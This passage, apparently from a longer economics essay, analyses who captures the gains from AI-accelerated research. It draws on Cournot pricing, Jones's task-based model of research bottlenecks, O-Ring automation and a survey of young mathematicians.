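Korinek and Suh (2024) are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines eventually do all of them. They add that scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce may worsen the decline. Restrepo's equation shows how such inputs could do this. Wages are tied to A, the value of a unit of compute, and A stays constant only because nothing except compute and people limits output.

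Experiments could be such a limit. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a fixed number of experiments, a hundredfold increase in cognition cut the payment for each unit of it by a factor of about 2,500. Owners of compute would lose, and so would workers who supply the same cognition as machines, because their pay would fall by the same factor.

Restrepo's result therefore applies to research only if compute can eventually do the experiments too, by running robots or simulating the outcome. Some limits are hard to remove this way. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, whoever analyses the results. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a related case, in which machines can't do one essential physical task at all, so people remain necessary however much compute there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a different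 bottleneck, the human effort of checking what AI has done.

The model also assumes abundant compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise its generality but say its predictions describe a world with both AGI and abundant computing resources. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity is a sign that compute is not yet abundant.

If it does arrive and anyone can build a data centre at a steady cost, owners of compute would earn little rent, like the laboratories in the earlier example. They would still receive almost all of the income, because they would own almost everything that produces it. Owning some compute would then matter more to a saver than having owned Nvidia early.

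### Why an AI developer might buy a laboratory

AI developers can also gain by owning the bottleneck themselves. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out one reason why in 1838. His example was brass, which is made from copper and zinc. If one company controls all the copper and another all the zinc, each sets its price without considering how a high price reduces the other's sales.

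Suppose a drug company needs two things, AI designs and tests from a specialised laboratory, and a single firm sells each. Neither has any costs. Demand for the combination is Q = 1 − P, where P is the sum of the developer's price p₁ and the laboratory's price p₂. The developer chooses p₁ to make its profit as large as possible:

profit = p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂), which is highest when p₁ = (1 − p₂)/2

The laboratory faces the same problem, so both firms charge 1/3 per unit. The customer pays a combined price of 2/3 per unit and buys 1/3 of a unit. Each firm earns 1/9, and together they earn 2/9.

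If the two firms merge, the new company chooses the total price. Its profit is P(1 − P), which is highest at a price of 1/2. At that price, the company sells 1/2 of a unit and earns 1/4, which is 12.5 percent more than the separate firms earned together. Customers gain even more, as their surplus, the difference between what the purchases are worth to them and what they pay, rises from 1/18 to 1/8.

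This is unusual, because mergers between monopolists normally worry regulators. The merger works here because the two products are complements. When a separately owned laboratory raises its price, the AI developer loses customers too, and only a joint owner takes that loss into account. The two firms could get the same result with a contract that fixes the total price, but they would have to agree on how to divide the gain.

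The argument fails if either side faces competition. If many developers offer equally good models at cost, which is zero here, the laboratory charges 1/2 and earns 1/4 by itself. A developer could still buy it, but the laboratory's owner would ask for the full 1/4. If many laboratories offer the same test at cost, the developer earns 1/4 without owning one. By Cournot's reasoning, a developer therefore has a motive to buy the owner of a slow, specialised screen or a trial network if its own model is also hard to replace. It has much less reason to buy a company that runs standard binding tests.

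### What AI developers have done so far

Several AI developers have moved towards laboratory work. Anthropic has set up a life-science research team with its own wet laboratory, for experiments with real chemicals and cells. In its first large project there, Claude agents identified a previously undescribed enzyme system linked to DNA repeats similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. According to 鲍, Anthropic does not plan to become a conventional biotechnology company that takes drugs through clinical trials. OpenAI has built GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for medicinal chemistry, protein engineering, genomics and laboratory workflows.

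Others want to own the drugs. Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has committed to taking AI-designed molecules into human trials. Anew Labs already has AI models, a laboratory and its own drug programmes. It used to be a division of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, which still owns most of it. Two American startups, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, were founded to combine AI models with automated laboratories.

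These moves fit Cournot's argument only loosely, because a developer that builds a new laboratory adds to the supply of tests instead of taking over a scarce one. A desire for training data explains them better, since a developer with its own laboratory can decide which failures are worth investigating. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggests another motive in a 2026 essay. Rivals can easily learn from a developer's models, so its lead is small and temporary, but a patent on a drug can turn even a small lead into years of exclusive sales. This motive follows from Teece's argument about complementary assets, because a developer with a weak hold on its invention has good reason to acquire assets that rivals can't copy.

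AI developers are spending far more to secure chips than on drug discovery. The investor Freda Duan estimates that if Anthropic reached $80 billion in yearly revenue and put 1 percent of it into drug discovery, it would spend about $800 million a year. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the next two decades, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) reports that the company now buys some of its chips instead of renting them all from cloud companies. Judging by these sums, Anthropic considers chips a more pressing bottleneck than experiments.

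Moving into a customer's business can also backfire. Catalini gives the example of the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of America's most powerful companies in the 1870s, which earned much of its oil-carrying income from John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. When an affiliate of the railroad expanded into oil refining, Rockefeller demanded that it withdraw and then moved his freight to rival lines. The railroad responded with a ruinous price war and faced a national strike the same year. Standard Oil ended up with the affiliate's assets. A drug company whose AI supplier starts developing competing drugs can likewise move its work to another model, without waiting for new infrastructure to be built.

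### Whether AI developers can keep their prices up

The main uncertainty about developers' profits in general is also how easily customers can leave. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that a company can change its AI provider by editing a configuration file. Customers also don't have the reason to stay that they have with a social network, where their friends are. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. At the time of the essay, MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

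The two models were not equally capable, so the price difference overstates the pressure. In a reply to the essay, a co-author of a European proposal for publicly funded AI wrote that Chinese open models seem to be falling further behind, citing an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But even a developer with a secure lead can charge for each advance only until a cheaper model can do the same work. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, which is noticeable but modest compared with the company's 47 percent sales growth over the same period.

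The economics of training models favor large developers. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that a model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for each additional query, so a large developer can spread its costs over more customers. One model can also serve many industries. A developer with more users may learn more from them. One with better internal models may build the next model faster, which could let a leader keep widening its lead. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently" reach the threshold it set for AI dramatically accelerating research progress.

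Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found intense competition in September 2024. Fourteen companies had matched or passed GPT-4 within a year of its release, and in side-by-side comparisons users preferred the best model to the second best only 52 percent of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms that sell the same product undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Firms cannot recover the cost of training at such prices, so some must eventually leave, and the survivors may then be able to charge much more.

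*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute, including the cost of training new models, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with pure Bertrand competition, at least for this company. But OpenAI's losses show that large revenue from popular models doesn't guarantee the same result.

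Closed models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls, still account for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to researchers at MIT and the Georgia Institute of Technology cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Customers therefore pay about six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. That difference could not last if the two were interchangeable and customers could switch without expense or effort.

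Brookings attributes the price difference to lock-in. Application developers build on one model's features, which makes switching to another expensive and risky. When OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly adjustments. But better quality could explain the price difference just as well. The distinction matters once a rival catches up, because only locked-in customers would keep paying.

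Anthropic's customers are so far staying and buying more. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. But Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they could leave. Anthropic can't leave its suppliers as easily. By Tully's count, 70 percent of the $630 billion in its main computing contracts can't be cancelled. If its customers switched to a cheaper model that was good enough, the chip and data-centre companies would still be paid and Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss.

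The 96 percent figure is also a share of revenue, and much of that revenue goes straight to the owners of computing power. The figure leaves out most of the value of open models, since a laboratory that runs one on its own machines pays no developer. Nvidia earns money from both open and closed models. Its agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, makes sense in Cournot's terms, because cheaper models leave customers with more to spend on chips.

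Data may determine whether developers can keep an advantage. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the economics, Gans (2026) distinguishes between the data that train a model, the data it needs for each new prediction and the market for the predictions themselves. In all three cases, he concludes, market power is temporary if firms can trade data, because a rival can pay to catch up, but lasts if they can't. A company with a large collection could share it at almost no cost but often refuses, even for a good price, because a sale would strengthen a competitor. In research, a rival can order its own binding tests, but it can't buy a developer's clinical trial results if the developer won't sell them.

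## The case that research workers and the public gain most

Research workers and the public might gain more than the owners of laboratories, data, chips and models, even though those owners can charge for their use. Research workers could earn more if AI takes over part of their jobs and leaves the part only they can do. The public could gain most if competition forces the owners to pass on their savings in lower prices.

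### How partial automation can raise pay

In Restrepo's model, pay has a ceiling because compute can do every kind of work. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study an earlier stage, when machines can do only some of a worker's tasks, and find that pay can rise. They keep Kremer's assumption that output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together. They also assume that a worker's time is limited, so spending more of it on one task makes the others worse. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend the freed hours on the rest.

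The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the equations. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines then do k of the tasks at quality θ, output changes as follows:

before: (ah/n)ⁿ

after: θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks, and AI takes over five of them at the quality the researcher used to achieve. The researcher now has twice as long for each of the other five and does each one twice as well, so output rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Output still rises if the AI does its tasks less well than the researcher did, as long as it reaches more than half the old quality.

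The table continues the example for other numbers of automated tasks, with the starting values set to 1.

| Tasks automated | Time for each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | none left | 1 |

Output peaks when machines do six of the ten tasks. After that, the researcher does the remaining tasks so much better than the machines that handing over another one lowers output. Automating all ten loses the whole gain, because the machines do each task only as well as the researcher did when doing all ten.

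Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the model that assessing a job task by task is misleading, because automating one task changes the value of the others. In the example, automating the first task adds 1.6 units of output, and automating the fifth adds 10.6.

Firms may also automate in jumps, even if the machines improve smoothly. If each automated task costs 5 units, automating one task loses money, but automating six costs 30 units and adds 38. As the cost per task gradually falls, the firm automates nothing until the cost reaches about 6.3 units, then automates six tasks at once.

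Finally, workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do in a job, overstate how many workers AI will displace when a job's tasks depend on one another.

The 32-fold gain is an extreme case, because it assumes quality keeps rising in proportion to time. In Kremer's version, quality can't exceed 1. If a researcher already does every task at a quality of 0.9, perfecting five of them could raise output by at most 69 percent. Extra time helps most with work that people do badly because they lack time.

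### What the pay rise depends on

Pay rises in this model only while people still do some essential task. Suppose a researcher has three tasks and can either split time equally and do each at quality 1, or do only one at quality 3. Before automation, output is 1, so an employer would pay the researcher at most 1. Free machines of quality 1 then take over two tasks. Output is 3 with the researcher and 1 with machines alone, so the employer would pay up to 2. If the machines improve to quality 2, output is 12 with the researcher and 8 without, so the employer would pay up to 4. At quality 3, the machines can do the last task as well as the researcher, so output is 27 either way and the researcher adds nothing.

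Marginal Revolution's blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026) takes the paper as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That goes further than the paper's result, which is about how much workers earn, not their share of income, and applies only to partial automation. Even a long period of partial automation may not keep wages rising. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a case in which people's share of tasks shrinks only slowly, yet wages stagnate in the long run.

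Researchers' jobs also depend on demand. If one researcher now produces what 32 used to, employers will keep all 32 only if someone wants 32 times as much research. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans writes that lawyers in that position might serve many more clients, or there might just be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

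Pay also depends on how many people can do the work that remains after automation. Gans cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert part of a job or the routine part. An accounting clerk whose software does the bookkeeping is left with the difficult cases, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise even as employment falls. If the software does the difficult part instead, more people qualify and pay can fall.

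### Which research jobs qualify

Laboratory technicians do physical work that reasoning can't replace, but the focus effect may do little for them. A technician who handles plates all day has few thinking tasks to hand over, so AI frees little time. Technicians gain mainly if cheap designs lead to more orders for tests, and that gain lasts only until enough other people learn the work.

AI could also make technicians easier to replace. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, argue that simplifying a job raises productivity but weakens workers' bargaining power, because anyone can then do the job. Warehouse workers, for example, once had to remember where products were but now follow directions from a handheld device. A technician who follows an AI system's step-by-step instructions would be in a similar position, though one who can get an unreliable assay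 to work would be much harder to replace.

Technicians who teach robots to do their work might earn more for a while. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, model a worker whose job ends once the AI has learned it. The threat of dismissal then does less to deter slacking, so the employer has to pay more to prevent it. The worker loses this advantage if the firm can credibly promise a bonus for finishing the training.

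Physicians who run clinical trials fit the model better. AI could search records for eligible patients, draft reports and read scans, leaving physicians more time to examine patients and judge whether a side effect is serious enough to stop treatment. A mistake in either task can ruin the trial or harm someone, and training new physicians takes many years. But hospitals can also reorganize the job. Gans describes how a radiologist's role might split when AI reads the images, with a senior clinician advising other doctors and a specialist monitoring the AI. In trials, one physician might supervise many sites while nurses do the examinations. That would raise the supervising physician's pay, but not necessarily the pay of physicians in general.

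People who choose research questions may lose work to AI. Better tools make a good question more valuable, but choosing one is also cognition, so a model may learn to do it. Funders may still want a person to decide how to spend their money. That would protect people who already control a budget more than junior researchers with good ideas, especially if one group leader with AI can direct work that used to take several groups.

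### Mathematics as a test

Mathematicians need few experiments, so their field shows what can happen to research workers when cheap cognition covers most of the job. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who considered mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no convincing example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. In May, an AI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that by November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

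Between these last two results, three mathematics graduate students at MIT surveyed other young researchers about how AI was affecting them. They collected 268 anonymous responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). About 85 percent came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post. According to DeepTech, more than three quarters had lost some motivation for research.

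Some of these researchers also pay the AI developers. Of the 181 who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62 percent used their own money. DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. More than half of those who used AI for research didn't enjoy it, and DeepTech attributes much of the spending to fear of falling behind. One respondent worried that a university would rather give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use than fund a $40,000-a-year postdoc. Another thought it just as plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

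That second possibility would require some human task to remain essential. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people do not yet understand. Brandenberger and colleagues use the term "proof digestion" for turning a checked proof into shared understanding, which includes giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. One respondent thought that specialising in explanation and teaching might offer better job security. But pay would rise only if someone wanted to pay for the explanations and AI remained worse than people at giving them.

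The survey measures mood and career plans, not pay or employment. Brandenberger and colleagues call it "an informal temperature check" and warn that their own views may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. They shared an online form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. The form was open from 17 September to 8 October, and almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

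The question about staying in academia also didn't ask for a reason. A survey in another field suggests that funding may explain some of the answers. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists for *Before the Exodus?* shortly after major changes to American science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than would have said so six months before. Many biomedical scientists do laboratory work that AI can't replace by reasoning, but this doesn't protect them from budget cuts.

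### Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep

Mathematicians may lose from AI while everyone who uses their results gains. Once a theorem is published, anyone can apply it for free. Even innovators who have something to sell may keep little of its value. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001 (NBER, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, 2004).

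Nordhaus studied how better technology affects prices and profits. If innovators kept most of the gain, profits would rise and prices would hardly fall. His estimate combines the share of the gain that innovators capture in the first year, which he put at 7 percent, with the rate at which their extra profits fade, which he put at 20 percent a year. These profits fade as patents expire, rivals imitate the product and better products appear.

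An innovation worth $100 a year to society would therefore earn its innovator $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 after ten years, while the public continues to benefit. If future years are discounted at about 9 percent a year, the innovator receives 2.2 percent of the total benefit.

The result also helps explain why American companies earned so little on their capital. Their after-tax profits averaged 5.9 percent a year over four decades, close to the cost of capital, and Nordhaus attributed only about 0.2 percentage points of the return to innovation. In a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) also covered individual industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains from innovation.

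These figures count only profits above a normal return, so they leave out inventors' salaries and investors' ordinary income. They are also averages for an economy in which most products have weak protection. Consumers may not receive everything that innovators don't keep, because the owners of scarce inputs can charge more when an innovation increases demand for those inputs.

Nordhaus's comparison with the dot-com boom is uncomfortable for investors in AI. Shares in computer, software and internet companies gained close to $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this gain could make sense if the companies kept 90 percent of the value they created. If they kept only the share he had estimated for the whole economy, the gain should have been about $400 billion.

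### How competition lowers prices

Laboratories that offer the same test can undercut one another, just as AI developers with similar models do. If each can run a binding test for $100, including a normal return on its equipment, competition should bring the price close to $100. This requires that customers can switch easily and that laboratories have spare capacity. A fully booked laboratory gains nothing by undercutting its rival, so the price stays high and the owner earns economic rent.

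When only one side faces competition, most of the benefit goes to the other side. The table extends the earlier example of a drug company that needs both AI designs and tests.

| Suppliers | Developers' profit | Laboratories' profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one laboratory | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Many developers, one laboratory | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| One developer, many laboratories | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |
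| Many of both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If only the developers compete, the price of designs falls to zero, which lets the laboratory charge more for tests. Customers' gain roughly doubles, but the laboratory's profit is twice that amount. If laboratories compete too, customers get all of the gain.

Even then, competition only pushes prices down to suppliers' costs, including what they pay for scarce inputs. An AI developer that sells at cost still passes Nvidia's margin on to its customers. Falling prices at Twist Bioscience suggest that competition among laboratories is already helping buyers of standard tests, while buyers of AI still pay more because chips are scarce.

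The size of the saving also matters, especially for workers, who lose as employees but gain as consumers. If a machine does for $95 what a person did for $100, the worker may lose the job while the price falls by at most 5 percent. If the machine does it for $1, the price can fall by 99 percent. Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

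In drug research, the customer in the table is a company, so patients gain only if that company also faces competition, which a patent prevents for years. NBER contrasts patented drugs, whose makers may keep a large fraction of the gain, with weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and improvements reach users through lower prices. If a drug company kept half of a medicine's value for 12 years and then lost all its extra profit to generic copies, it would receive about a third of the total value at the same 9 percent discount rate, or around 15 times Nordhaus's average.

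Cheap cognition could weaken this protection, as the binder project suggested. But each rival molecule needs its own clinical trials, and their cost limits how many competitors reach the market and how far the price falls before the patent expires.

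## How much experiments limit research when cognition is free

Laboratory owners gain from cheap cognition only if research needs their experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much faster a field could progress if machines did part of its work perfectly and the rest stayed as costly as before. Under his main assumptions, progress roughly doubles if AI only perfects what machines already do, but it could speed up more than 200-fold if AI also takes over nine tenths of what people do.

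### Jones's model of research

Jones treats research as a long list of tasks, such as framing a question, writing code or running a microscope. The rate of progress, R, depends on how much gets done on each one:

R = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of one task, and θ (theta) is a negative number that measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. This is the formula used earlier for cognition and experiments, with many tasks instead of two inputs and θ in place of ρ. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is therefore 1/(1 − θ), which is 0.5 when θ is −1.

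At that value, R is the harmonic mean of the outputs, so it stays close to the smaller ones. This is why output in the earlier two-input example could not exceed 2, however much cognition researchers had.

In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only a share of them, which Jones calls γ. Machines include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. Jones combines the productivity of all the machines into a single average, M. Each laboratory has a fixed budget, can't influence prices and divides its money to progress as fast as possible.

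AI can therefore speed up research by getting better at tasks that machines already do, which raises M, or by taking over tasks from people, which raises γ.

### The limits on progress

The limits are easiest to derive when θ is −1. If c is the cost of one unit of output at a task and D is the laboratory's budget, the best way of dividing the money gives:

R = D / (average of √c)²

The laboratory's spending on each task is then proportional to √c. If the cost of a task falls to a quarter, for example, the laboratory does twice as much of it and spends half as much on it, relative to the other tasks.

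This also means that tasks that take 10 percent of the budget account for 10 percent of the average in the formula. Jones assumes that a third of research spending goes to machines, because labour's share is about two thirds in American and international statistics. If machines become infinitely good, their tasks cost nothing and that third of the average disappears. Two thirds remains, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

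If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other machines don't improve, a sixth of the average disappears, and the limit is 1/(5/6)², or 1.44. If perfect machines do all of the machine tasks and take over a quarter of the human tasks, half of the average remains, and the limit is 4. The table gives these and two larger cases.

| Tasks that machines do perfectly | Original share of spending on all other tasks | Limit on progress | Limit if the other tasks can't expand |
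|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times | 3 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times | 15 times |

Jones's limits, in the third column, assume that a laboratory can use its savings to buy more of the remaining work at the old price. In the second row, perfect machines speed up progress 1.5 times by themselves, and the savings buy 1.5 times as much of the remaining work. If nobody can supply more of that work, only the machines' own speedup is left, as in the last column.

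Machines can get near the limit without being perfect. Progress speeds up by a factor of 1.68 when machines are 10 times better at their existing tasks, and by a factor of 2.04 when they are 100 times better. Improving them further adds little unless they also take over more tasks.

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. When θ is −1, AI cannot do this until it takes over about half of the human tasks, however well it performs them. If it takes over 60 percent, it must also become about 100 times better than today's machines, but at 80 percent a tenfold improvement is enough. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

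The largest numbers in the table should be read with some caution, because they assume that particle accelerators and animal facilities become perfect along with AI. If AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks but only half of machine tasks, and the other half is experimental equipment that doesn't improve, the limit falls from 225 to about 18. Even if AI took over every human task, the limit would be 36 because of the equipment.

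The same arithmetic works if we divide research into cognition and experiments instead of people and machines. If all cognition becomes free and experiments took a share q of the original spending, progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1/q². That limit is 100 in a field that spent 10 percent of its money on experiments, 4 in one that spent half, and 1.23 in one that spent 90 percent. These limits are higher than those in the earlier two-input example, where the number of experiments was fixed.

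All these figures also depend on θ. If θ is −0.5 (an elasticity of two thirds), the limit rises from 2.25 to about 3.4 for perfecting all machine tasks, and from 9 to 27 if perfect machines also take over half of the human tasks. As θ approaches zero, the limits disappear.

The limits apply to the initial speed-up. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, part of the gain fades as the field advances. Jones thinks this is likely for economic growth and for the steady improvement of computer chips.

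### Where the money goes

Better machines can end up with a smaller share of research spending. When θ is −1 and machines can do half of all tasks, their share is:

1 / (1 + √C)

C, the machines' cost advantage, is how many times more output a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. Jones's starting share of one third implies that C is 4. If machines become 100 times better at the same tasks, C rises to 400 and their share falls to just under 5 percent. The rest goes to the tasks they can't do.

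Machines' share of research spending rises when they take over more tasks. If the machines that are 100 times better also take over 90 percent of the human tasks, they receive 49 percent of spending. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to extend their models to laboratory work, since perfecting them only at reading and design would shrink the developers' share of research budgets.

The startup Capable built a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI, as Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

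The model shows where spending goes but not who earns rent, because Jones takes the prices of all inputs as given. He considers this a reasonable starting point because research and development makes up only about 3 percent of the economy. That is probably reasonable for technicians or electricity, which many other industries also use, but less so for research monkeys or clinical trial networks, which have few other buyers. One laboratory can order more animal studies without affecting their price, but the price may rise if every laboratory does so at once.

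As in the earlier laboratory example, rent appears when the remaining work can't expand. Progress then speeds up only as much as the last column of the table shows. The conditions that most benefit the owners of scarce experiments therefore also limit how much research speeds up.

### The evidence on θ

The most direct estimate comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones's *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). They used a formula like the one above to study how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, analysing each field separately. Jones reports that θ appeared to be negative in every field, with a median of about −1. At that value, two researchers whose contributions rate 1 and 9 have a joint result of 1.8, much closer to the weaker contribution than to the average of 5.

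But the study varied only people. Jones argues, correctly, that the same method would work for machines, though the answer could be different. Even a brilliant co-author can't rescue a paper that a careless one has spoiled, but that tells us little about whether a good prediction lets a laboratory skip most of its tests, as happened to some extent in the antibiotic project.

Jones also cites Amdahl's law from computer science, in which the speed of a whole system is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, so θ is exactly −1. Blekhman applies the law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

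Amdahl's law holds exactly when the steps follow one another and each slow step takes as long as before. Whether research meets these conditions is disputed, since a better hypothesis might make some of the later steps unnecessary. The law therefore explains why θ could be −1, but it isn't evidence that θ is −1.

Many of the delays that Blekhman lists happen outside experiments. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it is funded at all, and journals now need months just to find reviewers. These delays can limit research as much as a slow assay does, but nobody owns them or gets paid for them. If grant committees limit research most, much of the value of cheap cognition will go unrealized until funders speed up.

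Jones's third piece of evidence comes from his own field, economics. Economists often use regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to others. He estimates that one large regression would take him a lifetime to solve by hand but takes about a minute on his computer. Economics hasn't advanced at anywhere near that rate, and Jones takes this as a strong sign that θ is low. He makes a similar argument about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It vastly improved one important step in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

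This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect also depends on how important the faster task was. Cutting a calculation from 50 years to a minute makes it about 26 million times as fast. If calculation made up 1 percent of an economist's work, then even with θ at zero, where there is no ceiling, progress would be only 19 percent faster. If it made up 10 percent, progress would be 5.5 times as fast, which economists would surely have noticed. So the example rules out a high θ only if calculation used to be a substantial part of economics.

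*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses a similar list of tasks but sets θ to zero. This removes Jones's ceiling, so research effort keeps rising as AI improves. If AI does a third of the tasks and becomes 100 times better at them, research effort rises to 4.6 times its original level, compared with 2.04 times when θ is −1. The paper is about whether AI leads firms towards radical or incremental inventions, so it doesn't test which value of θ is right.

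*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models research output as the product of productivity in four stages: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. As in Kremer's model, poor testing lowers the value of everything else. But if design became 100 times more productive, output would also rise 100 times, even if testing never improved. Better design would stop raising output only if design productivity reached a limit of its own.

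The most important estimate here would be of θ for AI's reasoning and physical experiments. Jones proposes a way to get one. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could improve or worsen the work on some of these tasks and measure how much the final result changes. Until someone does this for fields such as biology, −1 is a plausible but not well-established value for θ there.

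### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Jones opens his paper with a quotation from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. Amodei compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more does little good once there are no planes left to fly.

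Amodei lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them;
- complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws and people's habits;
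- the laws of physics.

He nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. Besides analysing data, it would design experiments, direct people and laboratory robots, and invent new methods.

The estimate rests on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of clever researchers, not of experiments, limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise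 that they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

These arguments are reasonable, but they draw on famous successes. To know whether skill made the difference, we would also have to count the equally talented people whose experiments failed. A discovery can also seem overdue only because later experiments have shown that it works. Agrawal and colleagues also note that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that optimism helps them raise money.

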